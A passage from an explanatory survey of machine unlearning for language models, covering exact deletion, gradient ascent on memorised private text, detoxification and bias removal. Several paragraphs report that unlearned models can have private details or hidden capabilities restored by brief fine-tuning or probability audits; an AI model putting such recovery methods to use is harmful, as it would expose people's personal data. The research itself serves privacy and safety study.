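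Overshooting did less harm in summarisation. On SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, the original model scored 70.2 on the forget set by ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a human summary. The retrained model scored 42.4 and EUL scored 38.4, an overshoot of 4 points. Overshooting also matters little when the examples are wrong. After the researchers gave a tenth of the IMDB reviews false labels, unlearning those reviews raised test accuracy from 91.8% to 93.0%, slightly more than retraining did.

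For successive requests, EUL trains a separate unlearning layer each time and merges them. The merged layer should give nearly the same output as layer i on the data that layer i had to forget. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

$$W_m=\Big(\sum_i X_i^{\top}X_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_i X_i^{\top}X_i\,W_i$$

W_i is the weight matrix of layer i, and X_i holds the model's internal representations of the texts in request i. If each matrix were a single number, the merged weight would be the average of the layers' weights, weighted by XᵀX. For example, with layer weights of 2 and 5, and XᵀX equal to 3 and 1, the merged weight would be (3 × 2 + 1 × 5) / 4 = 2.75. After three requests, the merged layer had 92.4% test accuracy, compared with 91.0% for one layer trained three times over. The developer can delete the forgotten texts and keep only the matrices XᵀX, though these are derived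 from the texts.

SISA-A and EUL both use adapters, but only the first removes the deleted review's influence. In SISA-A, the review affected only an adapter, and the company discards that adapter's affected checkpoints. EUL keeps the frozen weights that the review helped to shape, and its new layer only compensates for that influence.

### Does resembling a retrained model show that the data is gone?

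KGA relies on the assumption that if a model behaves like one retrained without the forget set, the forget set no longer influences it. KL penalties became common partly because they make it easy to train a model to behave this way, and TOFU later used one in a baseline. The experiments give several reasons to doubt the assumption.

A model can match a retrained model's average score without matching its individual predictions. Wang and colleagues also tested KGA on PersonaChat, a set of conversations, using perplexity, which is higher when a model gives the real reply a lower probability. On the forget set, KGA's model scored 29.4 and the retrained model 29.5, but their perplexities on individual replies differed by about 52% on average. SISA differed from the retrained model by 56%, even though it had certainly deleted the data. So the distance to a retrained model didn't show whether a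 method had deleted the data or only adjusted the model.

KGA also makes the model treat every forgotten example more like typical unseen text, regardless of how it handled that example before. This improved the translations of forgotten sentences that the original model had translated badly, while retraining made those translations worse.

Tests that look for traces of deleted data can be too weak to show whether unlearning worked. Chen and Yang trained a classifier to tell forgotten reviews from retained ones using the model's internal representations. It was right 56.6% of the time after EUL, which is close to guessing. But it was right only 54.2% of the time on the original model, which had trained on all the reviews, so its low accuracy after EUL isn't evidence of forgetting.

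The most direct evidence comes from experiments in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). Models trained to match the outputs of a model retrained without the unwanted material still had hidden capabilities that an attacker could bring out. Training a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one removed them, so the result depended on the weights a model started from as well as the behaviour it copied.

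An exact deletion can also fail to resemble the retrained model it is compared with. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, fine-tuned a Llama model on TOFU's 4,000 questions and answers, then deleted 400 of them by repeating the training run without them. On one of TOFU's standard scores, the results before and after deletion differed by only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both were about 0.21 away from the official retrained model, far enough to fail the benchmark's usual test. These results don't show that the deletion failed, because the official model came from a different training run and the Llama model may not have learned much about those 400 questions in the first place.

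Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one is useful for catching failures. A gap of 27 points, like EUL's, is too large to be due to chance. But a small gap can't prove deletion, because models trained on different data can end up with the same weights, as Bourtoule and colleagues point out. They therefore offer SISA's training procedure as the evidence of deletion.

### Exact deletion at larger scale

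Newer exact methods still rely on the deletion procedure itself as evidence of forgetting, but aim to use less computation. For classifiers, *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (Tavory, Gade and colleagues, 2026) returns to Cao and Yang's idea of storing sums. The method trains a small base model on a random fraction of the data, usually no more than 1%, and sorts all the examples into bins of similar texts or images. Each bin stores a count and the sum of the base model's errors, and the system uses the average error to correct new predictions. If a bin holds 400 reviews with errors adding up to 20, the correction is 0.05. Deleting a review with an error of 0.4 leaves 19.6 over 399 reviews, and the correction becomes 0.049. Nothing needs retraining unless the deleted example was used to train the base model, which had a probability of 0.5% in the experiments. In that case,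 the whole system must be rebuilt.

Accuracy was within 2 points of SISA's on 11 of 15 data sets, and the expected deletion time was 4 to 483 times shorter on tasks with few classes. But that version removes only an example's label, because the text helped to define the bins. Removing the text as well requires building the bins from the small fraction alone, which makes the classifier less accurate.

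Abdullah X applies SISA's checkpoint idea to whole language models. The original run has to record the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. After a deletion request, the program returns to the last checkpoint before the first deleted example and replays the run with blanks in place of the deleted text. With Pythia 2.8B, all of the roughly 2.8 billion parameters matched those from a separate run without the deleted examples. The guarantee covers only this recorded further training. Replay saved almost no time when a random 5% of the examples were deleted, taking 3,136 seconds against 3,183 for the original run. For m scattered deletions in a single pass through the data, the expected share of the run to repeat is about m/(m+1), which is half for one deletion and 95% for twenty.

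Merging models avoids the replay. In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the same pretrained model separately on each person's data and add up the changes in the weights. If three people change a weight of 1.00 by 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01, the merged weight is 1.08. To forget the second person, the developer subtracts 0.05 and gets 1.03, exactly what the weight would have been without that person's data. To save space, the developer discards the individual changes and recovers them when needed by retraining the person's model, which requires that person's data and an identical computing environment.

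Simple merging fails when many people take part, because their changes interfere with each other. With 200 TOFU authors, the merged model was no better than one without fine-tuning. To avoid this, SIFT-Masks first assigns each weight a random direction, up or down, in which everybody's training may move it. If somebody's training would move a weight the other way, the weight stays unchanged, and a one-bit mask records this. When the model serves that person, it applies only the changes that the mask allows. This raised the probability of the right answer to 99%. Deleting 500 people one after another took 499 short training runs, compared with about 125,000 for retraining on everybody left after each deletion. The masks for 500 people take up as much space as 16 copies of the model, and the system has to identify whose mask to use for each query. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters.

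The largest of these systems works with data owners, such as publishers, instead of single users. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of several modules called experts. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on public text. Each owner then trains one expert on its own data, alongside a frozen copy of the public model, so the experts learn to work together without anyone pooling the data. With seven simulated owners, the full model had 37 billion parameters and averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model.

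If an owner withdraws, the developer removes that owner's expert, with no further training. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and hardly changed its other results. But removing an expert deletes the owner's whole collection. To delete one article, the news publisher would have to withdraw everything or retrain its expert, which took 50 billion tokens to train.

An expert can also leak its training data while it remains in use. The researchers gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and recovered 1.6% of the documents from the mathematics expert alone, 0.7% from the combined model and 0.1% from a model that had never trained on the mathematical data.

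Improving coordination between experts may slightly weaken the guarantee of exact deletion. Shi and colleagues offer an optional step that tunes the router on public documents resembling each owner's data. *MetaMoE* (2026) also trains the experts on such documents, because the router has difficulty coordinating experts trained only on private data. After an owner leaves, the router has still learned from documents chosen for their resemblance to that owner's data. Strictly exact deletion would require retuning the router without those documents.

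## Does reversing training erase memorised private text?

SISA and its successors only work for models trained with them. Many models trained without them can reproduce parts of their training text word for word, sometimes including personal details. In 2021 the chatbot Iruda gave out real people's home addresses and bank account numbers, and a lawsuit followed. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) proposed simply running training in reverse on the passages a finished model should forget.

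### Gradient ascent

For a passage x of T tokens, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x;\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where p_θ(x_t | x_{<t}) is the probability that the model, with weights θ, gives to the token x_t after reading the tokens before it. Ordinary training lowers this sum by subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. Gradient ascent adds it instead:

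$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x;\theta)$$

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. If the passage is "Ana Ruiz lives at 12 Mill Lane", each step makes the model slightly less likely to follow "lives at" with "12", and "12" with "Mill".

The term "reversed training" is slightly misleading, because the steps start from the finished weights and don't retrace the updates that made the model memorise the address.

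### When does a passage count as forgotten?

The developer has to decide when to stop, and Jang and colleagues base that decision on two scores.

Memorisation accuracy (MA) is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the real text before each one. A prediction is correct if the model ranks the real token as the most likely. A 200-token passage gives 199 predictions.

Extraction likelihood (EL) measures how well the model can continue the passage by itself. The program gives the model an opening, lets it write the rest, and calculates what share of the n-token runs in its output also occur in the real remainder. It does this for openings of many lengths and averages the results:

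$$\mathrm{MA}(x)=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})=x_t\big]$$

$$\mathrm{EL}_n(x)=\frac{1}{T-n}\sum_{t=1}^{T-n}\mathrm{overlap}_n\big(f_\theta(x_{<t}),\,x_{\ge t}\big)$$

Here f_θ(x_{<t}) is the text the model generates after the opening x_{<t}. Suppose the real text continues "12 Mill Lane Leeds LS1", the model generates "12 Mill Lane York YO1", and each word is one token. With n = 2, two of the four two-token sequences in the output also appear in the real text, so the overlap is 0.5. With n = 3, one of the three three-token sequences matches, so the overlap is 1/3. Jang and colleagues set n to 10.

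They count a passage as forgotten when neither score is higher than the model's average on text it has never seen. They measured these averages by testing each model on 10,000 unseen passages from the Pile, the collection its training text came from. For the largest model, the thresholds were 5.5% for extraction likelihood and 34.0% for memorisation accuracy. The second is high because many tokens are easy to guess, such as "States" after "United".

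These thresholds are based on typical unseen text, which may be quite unlike the passage in question. A model that had never seen a particular software licence would still predict much of it from other licences, but would get almost none of a random account number right.

### The experiment on GPT-Neo

Jang and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-Neo, a family of open models. They drew 32 passages of 200 tokens each from a public set of Pile texts that are fairly easy to extract, and repeated this with five random draws. To measure utility, they used nine classification tasks, mostly on common sense and science, and four dialogue tasks. Dialogue F1 measures how much a model's reply overlaps with a human's. The table gives averages before and after unlearning, in per cent except for the last column.

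| Model size | Extraction likelihood | Memorisation accuracy | Accuracy on nine tasks | Dialogue F1 | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 30.9 → 1.0 | 77.4 → 27.4 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 | 17.2 |
| 1.3B | 67.6 → 1.9 | 92.2 → 30.4 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.8 |
| 2.7B | 70.4 → 1.6 | 93.4 → 31.0 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 | 10.8 |

The largest model stopped reproducing the passages after about 11 updates and kept nearly all its abilities. The researchers estimated that retraining would have taken about 3.5 million times as much computation. But the smallest model lost nearly three quarters of its dialogue score, and even the 1.3B model lost about a quarter. The classification average doesn't show these losses.

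The damage also depended on the kind of text. In a separate test, the 1.3B model went through ten rounds of gradient ascent on eight passages, one kind of text at a time. Its average accuracy on the nine tasks fell by only 0.4 points for emails from the energy company Enron, but by 2.8 for medical papers and 4.5 for the background sections of patents. Jang and colleagues observe that structured text, such as lists of email addresses or code, tends to do less harm than ordinary prose. They leave the cause open, but one plausible explanation is that prose shares more words and constructions with the nine tasks. Legal texts were also harder to forget. After the same ten rounds, their extraction likelihood was still 12.1%, while the other kinds were at or near zero.

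Forgetting 128 passages at once substantially reduced accuracy at every model size. Splitting the same passages into four batches of 32 and unlearning one batch after another caused almost no loss of accuracy. Earlier batches stayed forgotten, and later ones took fewer updates. This would suit a company that receives deletion requests a few at a time.

The result did not hold when Lee, Rim and colleagues (2024) tried gradient ascent on OPT, a family of models whose training text contained fewer duplicates than GPT-Neo's. In *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models*, unlearning a single batch of 32 passages lowered the dialogue score of the 2.7B OPT model from 13.7 to 1.2, while GPT-Neo of the same size stayed at 12.3. After ten successive batches, OPT's score was 0.47. Lee and colleagues suspect that repeated text in GPT-Neo's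 training data helped it keep its abilities.

### Why gradient ascent collapses

Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability, relative to the other tokens. For a single prediction, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit z of token v is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v}=p_v-\mathbf{1}[v=x_t]$$

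where the last term is 1 for the real next token and 0 for all others. Gradient ascent therefore pushes the real token's logit down with a strength of 1 − p, and pushes each other logit up in proportion to that token's probability.

| Probability of the real token | Loss | Downward push on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.9999 |

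Ordinary training pushes equally hard in the opposite direction. The push fades as the token's probability rises, so training slows down as it succeeds. With gradient ascent, the push grows as the token is forgotten and stays close to its full strength afterwards. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that the loss also has no maximum at which the process would settle, because the probability can always move closer to zero.

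This does harm because all predictions share the same weights. For example, the model's last layer computes a token's logit by multiplying a list of weights for that token by a list of numbers representing the context. Lowering the logit of "Lane" after "12 Mill" changes the weights for "Lane", which also lowers its logit in similar contexts.

Suppose the logit of "Lane" in some other street name falls by 0.3 for every 1 it falls in Ana Ruiz's address, and all other logits stay fixed. Reducing the probability of "Lane" in her address from 0.9 to 0.01 requires a drop of about 6.8. The logit in the other street name then falls by about 2, which cuts the odds of "Lane" there to roughly an eighth of their starting value. If ascent continues until the logit in her address has fallen by 20, the address is hardly any better hidden, but the odds of "Lane" in the other street name are about 400 times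 lower than at the start.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) shows in a simple model that weights move away from their starting values at a steady rate, because the gradient stays about the same size on examples the model has already forgotten. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves for basic neural networks that both weights and gradients can grow without bound. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in practice, model utility collapses within tens of steps. According to *LUME* (2025), the resulting model can produce nonsense in response to any input.

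Early signs of this appear even in successful runs. Before unlearning, the 1.3B GPT-Neo could reproduce a publisher's list of office addresses. Afterwards it produced only about 3% of the list, but wrote "Level two is levels one and two together" in its place.

Later methods change the loss to limit or direct the updates that make a model forget. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) criticises gradient ascent for raising the scores of all other tokens in a large vocabulary, and introduces the inverted hinge loss to favour a likely replacement. Negative preference optimisation weakens the updates as forgetting proceeds.

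A developer can also stop early. *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models* describes short runs of gradient ascent on the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B, using far more text than Jang and colleagues did. One forget set held 2,000 files of computer code, split into 2,730 chunks of up to 4,096 tokens. The model's average on four tests of general ability fell only from 45.5 to 45.4. Its perplexity on the files rose from 2.40 to 3.53, close to the original model's 3.42 on similar files it had not been trained on.

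After unlearning, the model still predicted 78.2% of the code's tokens correctly, compared with 80.7% before unlearning and 72.9% on the unseen files, even though its perplexity suggested that it had forgotten the code. The two measures may disagree because the reversed training updates are strongest on tokens the model already finds unlikely. A few tokens with extremely low probabilities can then raise the average loss while most of the memorised text remains intact.

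### Unlearning each passage according to how well it is memorised

An average over passages can also hide individual passages that remain largely memorised. *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* (Bărbulescu and Triantafillou, 2024) applied gradient ascent to 32 passages that the 1.3B GPT-Neo had memorised, until average memorisation accuracy fell to the threshold of about 33%. Five passages still scored above 60%, while eight scored below 10%.

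Their alternative, selective gradient ascent, works on the most strongly memorised passages first.

1. The program measures memorisation accuracy for each passage and selects those above a limit, which was 70% in the experiments.
2. It runs one round of gradient ascent on the selected passages only, measures all the passages again and makes a new selection. It repeats this until no passage is above the limit.
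3. If the average is still above the threshold for unseen text, the program continues with the single most memorised passage, choosing again after each round, until the average reaches the threshold.

Passages can share phrases, so forgetting one may weaken or remove another. The program therefore measures everything again after each round instead of working through the passages in a fixed order.

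With 32 passages and the 2.7B model, ordinary gradient ascent left an average of 11.6 passages scoring below 15% or above 60%, while the selective method left 2.0. The selective method also kept slightly more dialogue ability (9.7 against 8.7), but took 29 minutes instead of 23. Its advantage was smaller for larger forget sets. With 512 passages, it left 6.6 outliers and gradient ascent left 9.4. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou chose the 15% and 60% limits by experiment, and some unseen passages are easier to predict, so a few of these outliers may be harmless.

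Selective ascent doesn't prevent collapse in small models. After selective ascent on 16 passages, the 125M-parameter model's dialogue score fell from 10.3 to 1.9, compared with 2.3 after ordinary ascent. Another method, first used against toxic output, trains the model further on the passages and then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. This left the score at 7.2.

A very low score is also a privacy problem, because it can reveal that a passage was deleted. To show this, Bărbulescu and Triantafillou replaced some words in a passage to make near-copies, then compared the model's loss on the original with its average loss on the copies. A model that never saw the passage should find all the versions about equally likely. If the original has a much higher loss, someone has probably made the model forget it. EUL's unusually bad results on deleted film reviews could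 reveal a deletion in the same way.

### Does failure to recite a passage protect the person it describes?

Both scores can miss the details that matter most, such as phone numbers. With n = 10, extraction likelihood counts only correct runs of at least ten tokens, so a model can reveal an eight-token phone number without raising the score if the words around it differ from the original. Those eight tokens are only 4% of the predictions in a 200-token passage, so a model could get them all right and still pass on memorisation accuracy.

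Memorisation accuracy also counts only the model's most probable token. If the right token has a probability of 0.45 and another has 0.5, the right token scores zero. But chatbots often choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and would then produce the right one 45% of the time. Lee and colleagues therefore propose averaging the probabilities of the right tokens. In their tests, models wrote text that resembled the original less after unlearning to a threshold on this measure than after unlearning to either of the older thresholds.

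All these measures test whether a model can reproduce a passage. Someone looking for Ana Ruiz's address would more likely just ask the model, which may have learned it from several documents. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou acknowledge this limitation and call for separate audits of the links between people and their private details.

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models revealed private details when asked directly. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on news articles and contact details from the Enron emails, then used gradient ascent to remove a fifth of the contact details. They also fine-tuned each model briefly on 50 examples to see whether the details would return. The table gives the share of details each model revealed.

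| Model | Direct questions | After brief fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 60.6% |
| After gradient ascent | 0.5% | 54.3% |
| Trained without the contact details | 0.02% | 13.1% |

Gradient ascent worked well against someone who could only ask direct questions. It worked much better than training the model to say "I don't know", which left the model revealing slightly more than before (16.7%). But a little fine-tuning, which anyone who downloads a model's weights can do, removed most of the protection. The comparison is not entirely even, because the unlearned model went through the 50 examples ten times and the other two models only three times. Still, 54.3% is far above what the model trained without the details could reach by guessing. Removing half the details instead of a fifth reduced the figure to 30.8%.

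The model also stopped revealing details it had not been trained to forget. Direct answers about the other four fifths fell to 0.4%, and fine-tuning brought 54.7% of those details back. Chen and colleagues found that the forgetting spread most to details whose gradients resembled those of the targets, with a correlation of 0.73, and that it was unrelated to who emailed whom. Since all the questions followed one template, gradient ascent may mainly have taught the model to stop answering questions of that form.

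Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for traces left after unlearning, without training the model further. They invented 400 people with birth years, blood types, postcodes and insurance numbers, and taught these details to a 7-billion-parameter model. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty to protect other knowledge, the model appeared to have forgotten every postcode in the forget set. An auditor with access to its internal probabilities could still recover about 97% of the postcodes' characters. The same audit did no better than chance on a model trained without those details. The postcode test covered just five people, but the researchers found similar traces for the other kinds of detail and in a second model. Unlearning settings that resisted the audit often seriously damaged the model's usefulness.

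Completely removing one person's data might still weaken other people's privacy. Saha and Sinha (2025), in *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches*, cite earlier work showing that a change to the training data can expose a previously safe record by making it easier to tell that the model trained on it. A company that honours Ana Ruiz's request may therefore need to check again how well the model protects people who did not ask for their data to be removed.

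## How is toxic and biased output unlearned?

Developers can list the training passages that contain a person's address, but they can't list the ones that make a model write insults, because that behaviour comes from a very large number of web pages, many of which also taught the model something useful. They therefore target the behaviour itself, which they define with either a program that scores text or examples of what the model should stop writing. Because there is no retrained model for comparison, tests count how often the unwanted output still appears.

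### Quark: training on scored output

In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-2 Large, an early model that only continues text, and 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. They scored each continuation from 0 (toxic) to 1 (non-toxic) using Google's Perspective API, a service that rates how rude or disrespectful a comment is.

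1. The model continues every prompt, and the program stores the continuations in a pool with their scores.
2. The program sorts the pool by score and cuts it into five bands of equal size, labelled 1 (most toxic) to 5 (least toxic).
3. The model trains on continuations from all five bands, with the band's label placed before the prompt.
4. The model writes new continuations with label 5 before each prompt. These join the pool, and the process returns to step 2.

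Each round adds text that the model generated with the best band as its target, so the score needed to reach that band tends to rise. A continuation that scores 0.8 might start in band 5 and later drop to band 3.

The training step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D^k}\Big[\ln p_\theta(y\mid x,r_k)-\beta\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid y_{<t},x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid y_{<t},x,r_k)\big)\Big]$$

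where x is a prompt, y a continuation from band k, and r_k that band's label. The first term is ordinary training. The second is a KL penalty, with weight β, that keeps the new model p_θ close to the original p_0. Once training is over, the developer puts label 5 before every prompt.

For the test, the model wrote 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless-looking prompts. The original GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts. After training with Quark, it did so for 3.5%, compared with 4.4% after training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Quark also kept the text more natural than PPO did. Perplexity, measured by a larger GPT-2, rose from 11.3 to 12.5 with Quark and to 14.3 with PPO. On short-story prompts, which were not used in training, Quark reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 61% to 1.8%.

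Since the Perspective API supplied both the training signal and the test score, the model could have learned the API's quirks. Human judges, a useful check on this, rated Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of pairs and more toxic in 7%. Lu and colleagues write that the judges preferred Quark to every alternative on toxicity, but on the main prompts Quark and PPO tied, with each rated less toxic in 12% of pairs.

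Quark also trains the model on its own most toxic continuations, under label 1. The model learns to tell the bands apart, and the developer then always puts the label for the least toxic band before the prompt. Anyone who could use label 1 instead would presumably get toxic text, so the method is a better safeguard for a chatbot behind a company's own interface than for a model whose weights anyone can download.

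### Task vectors: subtracting what toxic training adds

The subtraction that preserved more of a small GPT-Neo model's dialogue ability than gradient ascent did comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They first made the problem worse on purpose, by fine-tuning a copy of the model on toxic comments. The change in the weights is called a task vector, τ:

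$$\tau=\theta_{\text{toxic}}-\theta_{\text{original}},\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{original}}-\lambda\tau$$

If a model has only two weights, 0.50 and −0.20, and training on toxic text changes them to 0.80 and −0.10, the task vector is the difference, (0.30, 0.10). With λ = 0.5, the developer subtracts half of that vector, (0.15, 0.05), from the original weights, leaving 0.35 and −0.25. This moves the weights in the opposite direction from the toxic training. The method relies on the assumption that if moving one way makes a model ruder, moving the opposite way makes it more polite. The developer tries several values of λ and keeps the one that works best on held-out data.

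Ilharco and colleagues took the toxic comments from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity ratings. They sampled 1,000 texts from each version of GPT-2 Large and scored them with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. They measured utility by perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
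| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10 billion |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |

Subtracting a random vector changed nothing, so the direction of the subtraction matters. After gradient ascent, the model produced no toxic texts, but only because the training had wrecked it. The most informative comparison is with the obvious alternative, fine-tuning on polite comments, which left 18 toxic texts in 1,000, against 8 for the task vector, and raised perplexity slightly more. Counts this small are rough when each sample has only 1,000 texts.

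*Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does the same with LoRA, where the change to a weight matrix is the product BA of two thin matrices. To reverse the change learned from toxic training, the developer reverses the sign of B only. Reversing both matrices would leave the change as it was, because (−B)(−A) = BA. For example, if B were 0.4 and A were 0.5, the change would be 0.2, and reversing B alone would make it −0.2.

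On GPT-2 Large, reversed LoRA cut the share of toxic texts from 5.8% to 0.1%, while perplexity rose only from 16.4 to 16.7. In the same experiment, subtracting a full task vector left 2.0% of texts toxic. Zhang and colleagues suggest that LoRA disturbs unrelated abilities less because it changes far fewer parameters.

They also tried it on Alpaca-LoRA, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The vector they subtracted was the difference between Alpaca-LoRA and a copy trained further on 26,792 toxic comments, each paired with a matching instruction written by ChatGPT. With λ = 0.4, toxic responses to 100 toxic instructions fell from 20% to 6%. On 100 normal instructions, neither version gave toxic responses, but human judges preferred the original's answers more often (31% to 27%, with the rest ties). GPT-4 also rated the new model's answers slightly less helpful, at 7.63 against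 7.87. These losses are small, but they don't quite fit the paper's conclusion that normal answers did not suffer.

Subtraction preserves a model's other abilities only if the toxic vector contains little besides toxicity. Ilharco and colleagues found that the vectors for different tasks in image models were nearly at right angles, so subtracting one hardly moved the model along another. In a larger language model, the toxic vector seems to overlap more with other abilities. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain subtraction failed on Llama-2-7B because the toxic vector shared a component with vectors for unrelated skills, so subtracting enough to reduce toxicity also harmed those skills.

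The remedy was to compare the toxic vector with those of seven other fine-tuned versions of the model, trained on texts such as physics books and Roman novels, and to remove the part they shared before subtracting. In the two-weight example, suppose training on physics books also raises the first weight by 0.20. That 0.20 probably reflects fine-tuning in general, so removing it leaves roughly (0.10, 0.10) to subtract. With this correction, toxicity fell while accuracy on reasoning and general knowledge held up.

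### Finding the weights behind a stereotype

Gender bias is harder for a program to flag than an insult, because a sentence such as "The surgeon could not operate on his patient" is harmless by itself. The bias is the gap between the probability a model gives that sentence and the probability it gives the same sentence with "her". In one example from Yu and colleagues, BERT gave "his" a probability of 0.92 and "her" 0.07.

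Partitioned contrastive gradient unlearning (PCGU) uses 240 pairs of sentences about people in various professions. The sentences in each pair differ only in a pronoun.

1. For each sentence, the program calculates the gradient of the pronoun's probability.
2. It divides the model's weight matrices into rows or columns. Splitting BERT by rows gives about 114,000 groups of weights.
3. For each group, it compares the two gradients g₁ and g₂ by their cosine similarity:

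$$\cos(g_1,g_2)=\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}$$

4. It selects the k groups with the lowest similarity and changes only those, in the direction that lowers the probability of the stereotypical pronoun.

Suppose the gradients for a group of two weights are (3, 1) for "his" and (6, 2) for "her". The cosine is 1, so any change to the weights moves the probabilities of both pronouns in the same direction, and the group probably has to do with grammar. If the gradients are (3, 1) and (−3, −1), the cosine is −1, and any change that makes "his" more likely makes "her" less likely. PCGU changes only the second kind of group.

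Which pronoun counts as stereotypical is based on statistics from news articles, where about 96% of references to surgeons use "he". Yu and colleagues also tried using the model's own predictions, lowering the probability of the more likely pronoun at each step and raising that of the other. They expected this to prevent overshooting, but the bias scores hardly changed.

The main test was StereoSet, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to an anti-stereotypical one. The ideal score is 0.5. Utility is again how often the model prefers meaningful sentences to nonsense.

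| Model | Groups of weights changed | Stereotype score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (cased) | None | 0.569 | 0.873 |
| | 3,000 | 0.534 | 0.837 |
| | All | 0.513 | 0.596 |
| RoBERTa | None | 0.625 | 0.917 |
| | 22,000 | 0.570 | 0.839 |
| | All | 0.542 | 0.683 |

Changing all the weights removed more bias but ruined the models, so selecting which weights to change is clearly worthwhile. It is less clear how much bias the selective method removed. Scores on a second benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, barely changed, with BERT's going from 0.551 to 0.548. A stereotype score of 0.5 is also weak evidence of fairness, because a model that guesses would get the same score. ALBERT, a smaller model, scored exactly 0.500 before any unlearning, and it preferred meaningful sentences to nonsense only 57% of the time. A model could also score 0.5 if it were strongly biased in one direction on half the sentences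 and in the other direction on the rest.

The training pairs covered only gender and professions, but other stereotype scores also changed. The cased BERT's final religion scores ranged from 0.375 to 0.75. Yu and colleagues suggest that different biases may share weights, but they allow that the changes could be noise, which would explain such a wide range at least as well.

In *Can Machine Unlearning Reduce Social Bias in Language Models?*, Dige, Arneja and colleagues (2024) adapted PCGU from BERT, which fills in blanks, to models that predict the next token, as chatbots do. They compared it with subtracting a task vector, which lowered the bias score by 25.5% for LLaMA-2 and by up to 40% for OPT models. With subtraction, developers could also balance bias reduction against text quality by adjusting λ, which they could not do with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training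 a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

An earlier version of that work, *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (2024), reports that PCGU had no effect on bias in the larger models until it changed at least 20% of the groups of weights, whereas under 3% had been enough in the cased BERT. Bias may be spread more widely in the larger models, which would weaken the case for looking for it in particular places.

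### Gradient ascent with two safeguards

A developer may have neither a scoring program nor pairs of sentences, only a file of bad answers that users have reported. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, designed a method for this case. Each update has three terms:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\epsilon_1\nabla\mathcal{L}_{fgt}-\epsilon_2\nabla\mathcal{L}_{rdn}-\epsilon_3\nabla\mathcal{L}_{nor}$$

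$$\mathcal{L}_{fgt}=-\sum_{D_f} L(x_f,y_f),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{rdn}=\sum_{D_f}\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}L(x_f,y),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{nor}=\sum_{D_n}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0\,\|\,p_{\theta_t}\big)$$

L is the ordinary training loss on an answer, D_f holds harmful questions x_f with harmful answers y_f, and the ε's set the weight of each term. Suppose a user asks how to hurt somebody, and the answer in D_f recommends poison. The first term uses gradient ascent to make that answer less likely. The second trains the model to respond with unrelated text from Y, such as a fact about geography. Training on these useless but grammatical replies helps the model keep its command of language. The third term keeps the model's predictions p_θ close to the original's, p_0, on a set of normal questions and answers, D_n, by penalizing the KL divergence between them, summed over the tokens i of each answer.

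Yao and colleagues found that the loss on harmful answers rose to about 60 within 200 batches, which would normally suggest that the model had forgotten them, yet it kept writing insults until about batch 1,000. The loss covers only the recorded answers, and a model can be offensive in many other ways. They therefore kept training for three to five times as many batches after the loss had risen. They also found that the normal examples need the same format as the harmful ones. If the harmful examples are questions and the normal ones are passages from books, the model can learn to give bad answers to all questions.

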